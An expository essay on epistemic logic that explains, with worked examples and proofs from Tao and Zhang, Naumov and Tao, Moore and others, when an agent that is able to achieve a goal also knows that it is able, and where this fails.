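# Must a capable agent know that it is capable? The logical result and the evidence from learned systems

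## Being able, knowing it, and saying so

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), its modern form goes back to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists and economists now work on it alongside philosophers. It can make precise how ability relates to knowledge, including whether an agent (anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a robot or a language model) that is able to reach a goal also knows that it is able. For one definition of "able" the answer is yes, and Tao and Zhang's *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (2025) lists this principle as an axiom called "Knowledge of Ability". For other definitions the answer is no, and people often switch between definitions without noticing.

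### The traveller at the fork

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use an example to separate the definitions. A traveller comes to a fork and has to take one of two roads. She learns from a sign that one leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. In one sense she can reach prosperity, since one of the roads goes there and nothing stops her from taking it. She even knows this, because she has read the sign, but that knowledge doesn't help her choose the right road.

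| Where she might be | She takes the left road | She takes the right road |
|---|---|---|
| Left road leads to prosperity | prosperity | death |
| Right road leads to prosperity | death | prosperity |

The two rows of the table are indistinguishable states, meaning the traveller cannot tell from her information which one she is in. If the top row is the actual state, she has *objective ability*, because some action open to her would bring about the goal, whether or not she can tell which action it is. She also *knows that she has objective ability*, because each row contains "prosperity", so some road works whichever state she is in. But she lacks *know-how*, which requires a single action that would bring about the goal in every state she cannot rule out. No column in the table has "prosperity" in both rows, so there is no such action.

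Naumov and Tao write *p* for future prosperity and *a* for the traveller. S<sub>a</sub>p means "*a* has a strategy to achieve *p*", K<sub>a</sub> means "*a* knows that", and H<sub>a</sub>p means "*a* knows how to achieve *p*". At the fork, S<sub>a</sub>p and K<sub>a</sub>S<sub>a</sub>p are true, but H<sub>a</sub>p is false.

They then swap the two outcomes in the bottom row, so that the left road leads to prosperity in both states. The traveller still cannot tell which state she is in, but she no longer needs to. She now has know-how, although she has learned nothing new about where she is.

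A different change takes away her knowledge but leaves her objective ability in place. In a version of Naumov and Tao's voting example adapted to the road, two travellers vote, and they go left unless both vote for the right. In the top row, our traveller can secure prosperity alone by voting left. In the bottom row, she would also need her companion's vote, so no action of her own guarantees a good outcome. If the top row is the real one, she has objective ability but does not know it, because she cannot rule out the bottom row. Her companion, who can tell the rows apart, knows how to get them both to prosperity. A model with two starting states and two voters is therefore enough to show that an agent can have objective ability without knowing it. Any theorem that able agents know they are able must be about something stronger than objective ability.

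### Knowing that some action works, and knowing one that does

The gap between the traveller's knowledge and know-how comes down to the order of two phrases. She knows that *there is* a road that leads to prosperity. To have know-how, *there* would have to *be* a road that she knows to lead to prosperity. Let *t* range over the states she cannot rule out and *x* over her actions:

- knowledge of objective ability: for every *t* there is an *x* that works in *t* (∀t ∃x);
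- know-how: there is an *x* that works in every *t* (∃x ∀t).

The action may change from state to state in the ∀t ∃x form, but it must stay fixed in the ∃x ∀t form. An agent with know-how also knows that it has objective ability, because if one action works in every state, then each state has an action that works. The fork shows that the converse fails.

Logicians studied this pattern long before they applied it to action. Bob may know that somebody murdered Dave without knowing who did it. Philosophers call knowledge of the general fact *de dicto* and knowledge about a particular person or thing *de re*. Hintikka used the *de re* form in 1962 to analyse what it is to know who someone is. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, extends the analysis to knowing how and credits Andreas Herzig with pointing out a problem for logics of ability. If a formal language has one operator for "knows that"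 and another for "has a strategy to", the natural way to combine them is to put "knows" first, but this expresses only the *de dicto* claim that the agent knows some strategy exists. To express the *de re* claim that there is a particular strategy the agent knows will work, "knows" must come between the choice of strategy and its result. The strategy operator covers both in a single symbol, so nothing can be inserted between them. Naumov and Tao therefore use a separate symbol, H, for the *de re* claim.

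Wang's model of know-how comes from conformant planning, the AI problem of finding a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting situation. A robot following such a plan never has to find out where it started.

Know-how in this technical sense differs from know-how in ordinary English in at least two ways. Wang mentions a pianist with a broken arm, who may well say that she still knows how to play the piano although she cannot play it now. Under the definition used here, she lacks know-how for tonight's concert because no action open to her tonight would produce the music. (Wang handles such cases by adding a condition, so that the pianist knows how to play given a working arm, as a chef knows how to cook given the ingredients.) The definition can also attribute know-how where ordinary English would not, since people are able to digest food but few would say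 that they know how to.

### What it is to know something

All of this depends on the idea of a state that an agent "cannot rule out", which comes from the possible-worlds account of knowledge. On this account, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible scenario that the agent's information does not exclude. Hintikka described knowledge in 2007 as "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*.

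The encyclopedia's example is a woman called Zoe, who can hear the yard but cannot see it. There may or may not be a hen in the yard, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four possibilities. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two possibilities without a hen. Both remaining possibilities include a hen, so she knows there is one, but only one of them includes a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. If she wants to feed the hen without meeting a dog, walking into the yard would succeed, but she cannot know that from what she hears.

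On this account, one cannot know something false, because correct information never rules out the actual situation. The account also does not require the knower to have a mind. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply it to both human operators and the machines they supervise. They call all the information available to an agent at a given instant its local state, and they count two situations as indistinguishable for the agent exactly when its local state is the same in both. For example, a driver whose car has a warning light for low brake fluid knows, while the light is off, that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light might be broken, she does not know even that the fluid is above the critical level. An engineer can ascribe knowledge to a controller or a neural network in the same way, by asking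 what must be true of the world whenever the system is in its present state.

Memory counts only if it is part of that state. Naumov and Tao add a junction before their fork, and the traveller's choice there determines which of the two indistinguishable states she arrives in. If she remembered her choice, she would know which road to take at the fork. They assume that she does not remember it, so she still does not know which road to take.

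### Logical omniscience

A drawback of the possible-worlds account is what logicians call *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, however long and difficult the derivation. If an agent knows a statement, that statement is true in every state the agent cannot rule out. Anything that follows logically from the statement is also true in those states, so the agent knows that too. The agent also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all states.

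No person is like that. Moses and Shamo report Kurt Konolige's remark that a chess player with unlimited reasoning would know the outcome of the match right after the first move. Hintikka saw the problem at the start, writing in 1962 that it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows a statement merely because it follows from something else they know, since they may not see the connection. One common response is to keep the account but read it as describing what is implicit in an agent's information. Logicians have proposed several separate treatments of *explicit knowledge*, which is what the agent has worked out or can retrieve.

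Chess also shows how much the idealisation can hide. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, imagines an average player, Boris, who has a winning strategy against the grandmaster Bobby but cannot find it, though Bobby can see it. Werner says that Boris has the ability objectively, because the strategy is among all the logically possible ones, but not subjectively, because it is missing from the repertoire Boris can draw on.

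Unlike the traveller at the fork, who lacks information that a better sign would supply, Boris has all the information he needs. He can see the whole position on the board, so there is only one state he cannot rule out, and a strategy that wins in that state wins in every state he cannot rule out. By the definition above, Boris therefore has know-how, and if he is logically omniscient he knows that he has it. This is plainly wrong about Boris, because the definition depends only on what follows from an agent's information and leaves out the work of deriving it, which is nearly all of the difficulty for a chess player. Werner adds that an agent may have a plan in its repertoire without realising it.

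### Saying so, and why it matters

A *capability self-report* is a system's own statement about whether, or how probably, it can do a task. It is distinct from both having the ability and knowing about it. The traveller, asked whether she can get to prosperity, may truthfully say yes, meaning that she has the objective ability. Anyone who takes this as a claim of know-how and follows her is trusting a guess. An agent can also say yes without any basis and turn out to be right, have know-how and deny it, or stay silent when it matters. Tao and Zhang discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her about six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object, and did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had relied on the backup driver to step in, but the system had no function for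 alerting the driver. Tao and Zhang conclude that such a system should know its own capabilities and warn people in time. A system could meet either requirement without the other.

People now delegate whole tasks to AI systems, which in turn delegate parts of them to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that trust in whoever receives a task should match their true capabilities, and that an AI agent deciding whether to delegate needs an accurate view of its own capabilities, since keeping the task might be the better choice. This self-knowledge also affects what a system will attempt when failure has serious consequences. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent able to foresee its failures would be more useful to a criminal.

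What exactly have logicians proved when they prove that an able agent knows it is able, and for which sense of "able"? How much of that result holds for systems that learned their behaviour from data? Such a system may succeed at a task without having worked out that it will, and it also learned to produce its statements about itself.

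## The proof that an able agent knows it is able

Logicians have proved the principle for know-how and some closely related notions with a short argument. Suppose one action would achieve the goal in every state that an agent cannot rule out. In any of those states the agent would have the same information, so it would face the same set of states, and the same action would work throughout that set. The agent therefore has know-how in every state it cannot rule out, and on the possible-worlds account of knowledge, this means it knows that it has know-how.

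Tao and Zhang prove a version of the result that also covers agents that rule out possibilities their information leaves open, such as a car that has misclassified an object on the road.

### Tao and Zhang's game

Tao and Zhang call their models games, although nobody in them need be competing. A game has these parts:

- a set of *initial states*, which are the situations that might obtain before anyone acts;
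- a set of *actions*, from which each agent picks one;
- a set of *outcomes*;
- a set of *plays*, each made up of an initial state, a choice of action for every agent, and an outcome that can follow from them;
- for each agent, a *knowledge relation* ≡, which links the initial states that the agent cannot tell apart;
- for each agent, a *cognition relation* ∼, which links an initial state to the states that the agent, when it is there, takes to be possible.

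A game also specifies which basic statements are true at which plays. The same state and actions can occur in several plays with different outcomes, so the model allows for chance.

The knowledge relation is an equivalence relation: it links every state to itself, it runs in both directions, and it carries over along chains. It therefore sorts the initial states into separate groups, and within a group the agent cannot tell one state from another. The cognition relation has to meet two conditions, for any initial states α, α′ and α″:

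- (a) if α ∼ α′, then α ≡ α′;
- (b) if α ≡ α′ and α′ ∼ α″, then α ∼ α″.

Under condition (a), an agent never considers a state that its information rules out. Under condition (b), an agent that cannot tell two states apart considers the same possibilities in both. Tao and Zhang impose these conditions because they want a rational machine's cognition to be consistent with its knowledge. For example, a car that knows a sign is a stop sign should not recognise it as a no-entry sign.

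Neither condition requires an agent to consider its actual state, or any state at all. Tao and Zhang omit this requirement because sensors can fail. Their example is a video doorbell that cannot recognise a delivery person below −4°F.

For example, suppose a car's sensors detect an object on the road ahead. The object is either a pedestrian or an empty plastic bag, but the car does not have enough information to tell which. The car can brake or drive on.

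| What is on the road | The car brakes | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | the car stops, nobody is hurt | the pedestrian is hurt |
| A plastic bag | the car stops, nobody is hurt | the car keeps going, nobody is hurt |

This game has one agent, two initial states and four plays. The knowledge relation links the two states, but the cognition relation can vary. A cautious car considers both states, while a hasty car, whose software has labelled the object a bag, considers only the bag state, whichever state it is in. Both cars satisfy conditions (a) and (b).

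### What "able" means in this system

Tao and Zhang evaluate statements at plays. They define knowledge in the usual way and apply it to what the agent knows before anybody acts. The statement Kφ ("the agent knows that φ") is true at a play starting in state α if φ is true at every play that starts in a state the agent cannot tell apart from α.

The system's central clause defines ability. Aφ is true at a play starting in α if there is an action *d* such that φ is true at every play that starts in a state α′ with α ∼ α′ and in which the agent does *d*. As with know-how, a single action has to work in every state of a set, here those that the agent considers. It also has to work whatever the other agents do and whatever happens by chance. Tao and Zhang call this *cognitive ability*.

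Both cars have the cognitive ability to make sure that nobody is hurt, because braking works in both states. The cautious car lacks the cognitive ability to do this without stopping, since driving on would hurt a pedestrian if there is one. The hasty car has this ability, because driving on works in the only state it considers. It has the ability even when a pedestrian is on the road and no action would keep everyone safe without stopping the car.

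Cognitive ability therefore does not guarantee objective ability. Tao and Zhang accept this and apply it to a 2023 crash in which a Tesla that was allegedly driving itself failed to slow down for a school bus showing its stop sign and struck a teenager. In their terms, the car had the cognitive ability for "it is safe to drive" even though it was not safe to drive.

Know-how is the special case in which the agent considers every state consistent with its information, as the cautious car does. An agent with know-how also has cognitive ability, because an action that works in all those states works in whichever of them the agent considers. The hasty car shows that an agent can have cognitive ability without know-how.

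### The proof, line by line

The Knowledge of Ability axiom, Aφ → KAφ, means that if an agent has the cognitive ability to bring about φ, it knows that it has this ability. Tao and Zhang prove that the axiom holds in every game (their Lemma 4.2).

1. Suppose Aφ is true at a play that starts in α. By the clause for ability, there is an action, call it *d*₀, such that φ is true at every play in which the agent does *d*₀ and which starts in a state that the agent considers from α.
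2. To show that KAφ is true at the same play, take any state α′ that the agent cannot tell apart from α, and any play that starts in α′. It is enough to show that Aφ is true at that play.
3. For this, some action has to work in all the states that the agent considers from α′. Try *d*₀ again.
4. Take any state α″ that the agent considers from α′. Since α ≡ α′ and α′ ∼ α″, condition (b) gives α ∼ α″. So the agent considers α″ from α as well.
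5. By line 1, φ is true at every play that starts in α″ and in which the agent does *d*₀. So *d*₀ works from α′ too, and Aφ is true there. Since α′ could be any state that the agent cannot tell apart from α, KAφ is true.

Suppose a bag is on the road and the cautious car is able to avoid hurting anyone by braking. The car cannot rule out that there is a pedestrian. But if there were one, the car would still consider the same two states possible, and braking would still work in both. The car is therefore able in both states, which means that it knows it is able.

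The key step is line 4, which uses only condition (b). Tao and Zhang need condition (a) for a different axiom, by which an agent that can bring about φ and knows that φ implies ψ can also bring about ψ. The proof doesn't require the agent's cognition to be accurate, so even with a pedestrian in front of it, the hasty car also knows that it has the cognitive ability to avoid hurting anyone without stopping. The agent knows of its ability because of how the states relate to one another, so the proof has no step in which the agent finds *d*₀ or checks that it works.

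### An agent that lacks the ability knows that it lacks it

Tao and Zhang use the axiom to derive a corresponding result about inability, ¬Aφ → K¬Aφ, where ¬ stands for "not". It says that an agent that lacks the cognitive ability to bring about φ knows that it lacks it. The derivation adds three standard principles about knowledge. First, whatever an agent knows is true. Second, an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, including everything provable in the system. Third, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it, which is called *negative introspection*.

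1. Turning the axiom around gives ¬KAφ → ¬Aφ. If the agent does not know that it has the ability, it does not have it.
2. The agent knows this too, because it knows whatever the system can prove. So if it knows that it does not know that it has the ability, it also knows that it lacks the ability: K¬KAφ → K¬Aφ.
3. Suppose now that the agent lacks the ability. Since it can only know truths, it does not know that it has the ability.
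4. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know this.
5. By line 2, it knows that it lacks the ability.

Together, the two results imply that an agent always knows whether it has a given cognitive ability, because within any group of states it cannot tell apart, it has the ability in all of them or in none.

The cautious car lacks the know-how to keep going without hurting anyone, and by the mirror result it knows that it lacks it. But if the object is a bag, driving on would hurt no one, so the car has the objective ability and doesn't know it. An engineer who heard the car report "I know that I can't" would have to interpret "can't" as being about know-how.

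### The same principle for know-how

Naumov and Tao had already proved both results for know-how itself. Their models have one indistinguishability relation per agent and no separate cognition relation. They call Hφ → KHφ *strategic positive introspection* and ¬Hφ → K¬Hφ *strategic negative introspection*, where H again stands for know-how.

Their modified fork illustrates the positive principle. The left road now leads to prosperity in both states. Hp is therefore true in both states that the traveller cannot rule out, so KHp is true as well.

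Naumov and Tao take the opposite approach to Tao and Zhang, adopting the negative principle as an axiom and deriving the positive one from it. They prove by contradiction that the negative principle holds in all their models. Suppose an agent lacks know-how in state *w* but has it in a state *u* that it cannot distinguish from *w*. Then some choice works in every state indistinguishable from *u*. The same states are indistinguishable from *w*, so that choice also gives the agent know-how in *w*, which contradicts the assumption.

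The proof covers groups of agents, called coalitions, and treats an individual as a coalition of one. A coalition can rule out a state if at least one member can, so it knows whatever follows from its members' pooled information. In one example, three agents *a*, *b* and *c* vote left or right, and the majority decides. In the actual state, a vote for the right reaches the goal. Agents *a* and *b* cannot, even together, exclude a state in which they would have to vote left. Agents *b* and *c* cannot exclude another state, but a vote for the right succeeds there too. Any two of the three can force the result, and both of these pairs know that they can. Of the two pairs, only *b* and *c* have know-how, and by strategic positive introspection they also know, in the pooled sense, that they have it.

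*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives a third version. Its example is a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will work and surgery is not an option. If there is one, the pills may or may not work, but surgery certainly will. The doctor knows that some treatment would cure the pain, but cannot name one that is certain to. If a test for the allergy is available, the doctor knows how to cure the pain, because testing and then choosing the treatment by the result works in either case.

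Fervari and colleagues define a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to each group of indistinguishable states, and the agent must be able to perform that action in every state in the group. An agent knows how to achieve φ if some such strategy always ends after finitely many steps with φ known to be true. Their axiom Khφ → KKhφ, where Kh means "knows how", then needs almost no proof. Whether Khφ is true depends only on which group the agent's state belongs to, so Khφ is true in every state in the group or in none. They derive the negative principle from the positive one in six lines, using the same steps that Tao and Zhang later used.

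| | What has to stay the same | Across which states | Axiom | Derived result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Zhang | one action | those the agent considers | having the ability implies knowing it | lacking it implies knowing that |
| Naumov and Tao | one choice for each member of the coalition | those the coalition cannot rule out | lacking know-how implies knowing that | having it implies knowing it |
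| Fervari and colleagues | one strategy | those the agent cannot rule out | having know-how implies knowing it | lacking it implies knowing that |

### What the proofs have in common

The three proofs use the same argument about sets. For any state *s*, let C(*s*) be the set of states in which an action has to work for the agent to count as able in *s*. An action that works in every state of a set also works in every state of any subset. So if the agent is able in *s*, it is also able in any state *t* for which C(*t*) is a subset of C(*s*). If C(*t*) is a subset of C(*s*) for every *t* that the agent cannot tell apart from *s*, an able agent knows that it is able. If C(*s*) is also a subset of C(*t*) for every such *t*, an agent that is not able in *s* is not able in any of those states, so it knows that it is not able.

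For know-how, C(*s*) is the group of states that the agent cannot tell apart from *s*. Every state *t* in that group has the same group, so C(*t*) equals C(*s*). For cognitive ability, C(*s*) may be smaller, but condition (b) makes it the same for every state in the group. For objective ability, C(*s*) contains only *s*, because the action has to work only in the actual state. If *t* is a different state, C(*t*) contains only *t* and does not lie inside C(*s*), so the argument fails and the theorem does not extend to objective ability.

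### From Moore's safe to the modern logics

These logics formalise an older idea, that an agent cannot act on a goal unless it knows which action to take. Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, combined a possible-worlds logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) lists the axioms, among them a definition of "can": an agent can bring about a result if there is a command such that the agent knows that carrying it out would have that result. The words "there is a command" come before "knows", as they must for know-how. (The handout also points out that English "can" comes from a Middle English verb meaning "to know how".)

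Moore's test problem was to prove that John, standing at a locked safe, can open it. The premise is that John knows which combination is right. The same sequence of numbers is then correct in every world compatible with what he knows, so one command, dialling that sequence, opens the safe in all of them. If John knew only that the safe has a combination, the right sequence would vary from world to world, and no single command would open the safe in all of them.

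Planning programs of the time had no general way to express this. In STRIPS, an early planner, a programmer described each action by its preconditions and the facts it made true or no longer true. The programmer could have added "knows the combination" to the preconditions for dialling the safe, "knows the number" to those for telephoning, and so on for every action. Moore (1980), in an expanded treatment also called *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, replaced these separate entries with the single requirement that the agent know what action to take. "Dial the combination of the safe" refers to different actions in different worlds, while "Dial 11L-22R-33L" refers to the same action in all of them. An agent that knows this action is the right one can carry it out.

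Moore used the same example against a 1969 proposal by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They suggested, roughly, that a person can open a safe if some action is feasible for that person and would open it. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, dialling it is feasible for anyone who understands how combination locks work, and it will open the safe. The proposal therefore implies that anyone who understands these locks can open the safe without knowing the combination, because it describes objective ability when McCarthy and Hayes needed to describe know-how.

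Moore's definition of "can" implies that whoever can bring something about knows that they can. Suppose one command works in every world compatible with what John knows. It also works in every world compatible with what he knows in any of those worlds, provided that these are all among the original worlds. This condition is positive introspection, and Moore kept it throughout. The 1977 axioms made knowledge an equivalence relation, which also implies that whoever cannot bring something about knows that they cannot. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gave up negative introspection because people who believe something false do not know it but usually think they do. If the 1977 definition is read in this weaker logic, the first result still holds but the second does not. For example, someone who is wrong about a safe's combination cannot open the safe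 but is unlikely to know it.

Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, applied Moore's approach to agents that gather information as they act. The situation calculus is a formal language for describing how actions change the world. In their example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a monster. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" is correct, but the agent cannot carry it out unless it can first look through a window in one of the doors. By their definition, an agent can achieve a goal if there is a rule for choosing actions such that the agent knows both that following the rule will achieve the goal and that it will know the next action at every step. They required both positive and negative introspection, so both results follow from the definition.

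Lespérance and colleagues also defined weaker notions of ability for which the principle fails. Consider the program "check whether P is true; as long as it is false, wait". If P is true, an agent can run this program to its end, because it will find P true and stop. But before it checks, the agent does not know that the program will ever end, so it does not know that it can execute the program. The weaker notions require the agent to have a strategy that works, but do not require it to know that the strategy works. Adding this requirement gives what they call smart knowing how, and an agent that has this also knows that it does.

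Their paper describes a case of delegation in which one agent draws up a plan and makes sure that a second agent can carry it out, even if the second makes the plan's open choices arbitrarily. The second agent need not know that it has this ability, as long as it trusts the first.

### What soundness and completeness add

Proving that Aφ → KAφ holds in every game doesn't settle whether other general principles connect knowledge and ability. Tao and Zhang address that question with a full axiom system. Besides the laws of propositional logic and two rules of inference, it has six axioms. Three are the standard ones for knowledge: what an agent knows is true, an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't (negative introspection). The fourth is Knowledge of Ability, Aφ → KAφ. The fifth is that an agent able to achieve φ can also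 achieve anything it knows follows from φ. The sixth is ¬A⊥, which means that no agent can bring about a contradiction.

A system is *sound* if everything derivable in it is true in all the models, and Lemma 4.2 is the part of the soundness proof that deals with Knowledge of Ability. The part that deals with ¬A⊥ assumes that a suitable play exists, which the definition of a game does not guarantee, but Lemma 4.2 needs no such assumption. A system is *complete* if everything true in all the models is derivable in it. Tao and Zhang prove that their system is complete by showing that whenever a statement does not follow from a set of assumptions in the system, there is a game with a play at which the assumptions are true and the statement is false.

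Because the six axioms are complete, any further principle either follows from them or is false in some game. For example, the car is a counterexample to the principle that an agent able to bring about φ and able to bring about ψ must be able to bring about both together. It can stop by braking and can keep going by driving on, but no action does both.

The completeness proof also shows how closely the Knowledge of Ability axiom is tied to condition (b), which requires that an agent's abilities not change between states it cannot tell apart. The condition makes the axiom true, and the proof uses the axiom to show that a particular game meets the condition. Tao and Zhang build this very large game out of the formal language itself. Its outcomes are maximal consistent sets of statements, meaning sets to which nothing can be added without a contradiction. Its actions are the statements themselves,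 so an agent able to bring about φ does so by "doing φ". The construction counts as a game only if it satisfies condition (b), and the Knowledge of Ability axiom guarantees that it does.

Fervari and colleagues prove that their logic is sound and complete. They also prove that it is *decidable*, which means that a mechanical procedure can determine, for any statement in the language, whether it is true in all the models.

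Naumov and Tao prove soundness and completeness for a system that combines knowledge, know-how and objective ability. Both Hφ → KHφ and Hφ → KSφ are derivable in it, with S for objective ability as before. Sφ → KSφ is not derivable, because the system is sound and the formula is false in the two-voter example, which is one of the system's models.

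## Which assumptions the proof depends on

The proof that a capable agent knows it is capable uses assumptions about what capability is, which states the agent can tell apart, and which actions can occur. Changing one assumption at a time shows which parts of the result depend on it.

### Objective ability in place of know-how

The two-voter example shows that an agent can have objective ability without knowing it. In the original model, which Naumov and Tao label T<sub>5</sub>, the states are *u* and *v*, and D wins unless both agents, *a* and *b*, vote for C. Only *b* can tell the states apart.

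| State | If D wins | If C wins | Can *a* secure prosperity alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | prosperity | death | yes, by voting D |
| *v* | death | prosperity | no, *b* would have to vote C as well |

In *u*, S<sub>a</sub>p is true, but K<sub>a</sub>S<sub>a</sub>p is false because *a* cannot rule out *v*.

In another of Naumov and Tao's models, the actual state leads to prosperity however anyone votes, but neither voter knows this. Each is unable to rule out a different state in which prosperity is not guaranteed. If they pool what they know, they can rule out both states. They then know that prosperity is unavoidable and, under the definition, they know how to bring it about, since any votes will do.

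### Whether the theorem is true by definition

If the theorem holds only for know-how, a sceptic can object that it is true by definition, since know-how depends on a whole group of indistinguishable states and not on which of them the agent is in. Naumov and Tao treat the principle this way. They recall what Hφ means and infer in the next sentence that Hφ → KHφ is always true. In Wang's *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), know-how doesn't depend on the actual state at all. Someone knows how to achieve a goal under a given condition if a single sequence of actions reaches the goal from every state that meets the condition. The claim that they know how is therefore true in every state of a model or in none, and if it is true, any agent in the model would trivially know it.

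The sceptic is right about the logic, since the proof uses only the definitions, but there are independent reasons for defining ability this way. An agent has to choose its action using the information it has, which is the same in all the states it cannot tell apart. Agent *a* cannot follow the instruction "vote D if the state is *u*", because she cannot tell when it applies. Wang makes a similar point with a lottery. Somebody who happened to buy the winning ticket was able to win, but did not know how to win, because she could not guarantee the result. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (Or Could Have Been) Able*, likewise describes know-how as what guides skilled, intentional action, such as a champion pole vaulter's jump.

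The objection does limit the theorem's use. Before applying it to a real agent, one must show that the agent has know-how. A record of successes does not show this, because each success required only an action that worked in the actual state at the time.

The model must also contain enough states. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* that the structure of a game is background knowledge for all the agents in it. An agent in such a model therefore always knows what an action would do in a given state. To represent an agent that is unsure about the effects of its actions, the modeller has to add states, as at the fork, where the two states differ only in where the roads lead. A modeller who leaves out one of these states attributes knowledge to the agent that it does not have.

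### Ten states in a row

The theorem follows from the definition of know-how only if indistinguishability is *transitive*, meaning that if an agent cannot tell *s* from *t* and cannot tell *t* from *u*, it cannot tell *s* from *u*. Imprecise senses and instruments often violate this condition, since many differences too small to notice can add up to an obvious one.

Suppose there are ten states, numbered 1 to 10, such as water levels in a tank. The agent cannot tell adjacent states apart, but it can distinguish any other pair. One of its actions succeeds only in states 1 to 5, and its other actions always fail.

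| Actual state | The action would succeed | The agent has know-how | The agent knows that it has know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 to 10 | no | no | no |

In state 4, the agent cannot rule out states 3, 4 and 5. The action succeeds in all of them, so the agent has know-how. In state 5, it cannot rule out states 4, 5 and 6, and the action fails in state 6, so it lacks know-how. Since an agent in state 4 cannot rule out being in state 5, it does not know that it has know-how. The proof fails here because the agent can rule out state 6 when it is in state 4 but not when it is in state 5.

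In state 4, the agent knows exactly those statements that are true in states 3, 4 and 5, so its knowledge is logically closed. It knows that the action will succeed, but it does not know that it knows this. The theorem therefore requires more than logical closure. It also requires positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it.

Each further level of self-knowledge holds in one fewer state. The agent has know-how in states 1 to 4, knows that it does in states 1 to 3, and knows that it knows this in states 1 and 2. The next level holds only in state 1, and the level after that holds in no state. The companion result about inability also fails, because an agent in state 5 lacks know-how but cannot rule out being in state 4, where it would have it.

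Part of the theorem survives. In state 4 the agent still knows that it has *objective* ability, because the action would succeed in every state it cannot rule out. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Knowing-How under Uncertainty*, give a general rule that covers both the failure and what remains. They attach a margin of uncertainty to each operator and measure the distance between states:

H<sup>c+d</sup>φ → K<sup>c</sup>H<sup>d</sup>φ

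H<sup>d</sup>φ means that one action achieves φ from every state within distance *d* of the actual one, and K<sup>c</sup> means that something is true in every state within distance *c* of the actual one. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a state *s* is within *c* of the actual state, then every state within *d* of *s* is within *c* + *d* of the actual state. An action that works from every state within *c* + *d* of the actual state therefore also works from every state within *d* of *s*.

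When *d* = 0, H<sup>0</sup>φ is objective ability, so the rule gives the part that survives. When *c* and *d* are equal, an agent is sure to know that it has know-how if it has an action that works across twice its margin of uncertainty. In the row of ten, such an action must work up to two steps away, and the agent has one only in states 1 to 3.

Naumov and Tao give the example of a self-driving truck approaching a junction while a car on the other road ignores a stop sign. The truck can avoid a collision by accelerating if the car is doing at most 58 mph, and by braking if the car is doing at least 56 mph. The car's actual speed is 55 mph. With a radar accurate to ±6 mph, the truck knows only that the speed is between 49 and 61, and neither manoeuvre is safe across that whole range. With a radar accurate to ±2 mph, the range is 53 to 57, and accelerating is safe throughout it, so the truck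 has know-how. But that range includes 56.5, and if the car were doing 56.5, the radar's range would be 54.5 to 58.5, and neither manoeuvre would be safe throughout it. Naumov and Tao conclude that a second car, measuring to ±2 mph, does not know that the truck has know-how, and by the same reasoning, neither does the truck.

### Williamson's argument from margins for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that human knowledge works like the row of ten. He imagines Mr Magoo looking at a distant tree 666 inches tall, and derives a contradiction from positive introspection.

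1. Mr Magoo can see that the tree is not 1 inch tall, so he knows this.
2. His eyes cannot separate heights an inch apart. If the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it was not 1 inch tall, and the same goes for any other pair of neighbouring heights. He has thought about his eyesight and knows all this.
3. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows the tree is not 1 inch tall.
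4. From lines 2 and 3 it follows that the tree is not 2 inches tall. If his knowledge is logically closed, he knows this too.
5. The same reasoning rules out 3 inches, then 4, and after 665 rounds Mr Magoo knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is, and nobody can know something false.

At least one of the assumptions has to go. Williamson keeps the claims about eyesight and logical closure, and rejects positive introspection.

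The main reply is that the argument conflates two kinds of knowledge. Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré, in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, distinguish what someone knows by perception from what they know in other ways. Line 2 is plausible if it is about what Mr Magoo can know by looking. In the first round, he knows by looking that the tree is not 1 inch tall. But he has only inferred that it is not 2 inches tall, and the limits of his eyesight do not restrict what he can infer. The argument therefore cannot proceed to the second round, and positive introspection can be kept. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly replies that a margin for error describes what an agent learns from one inexact observation, not everything the agent knows.

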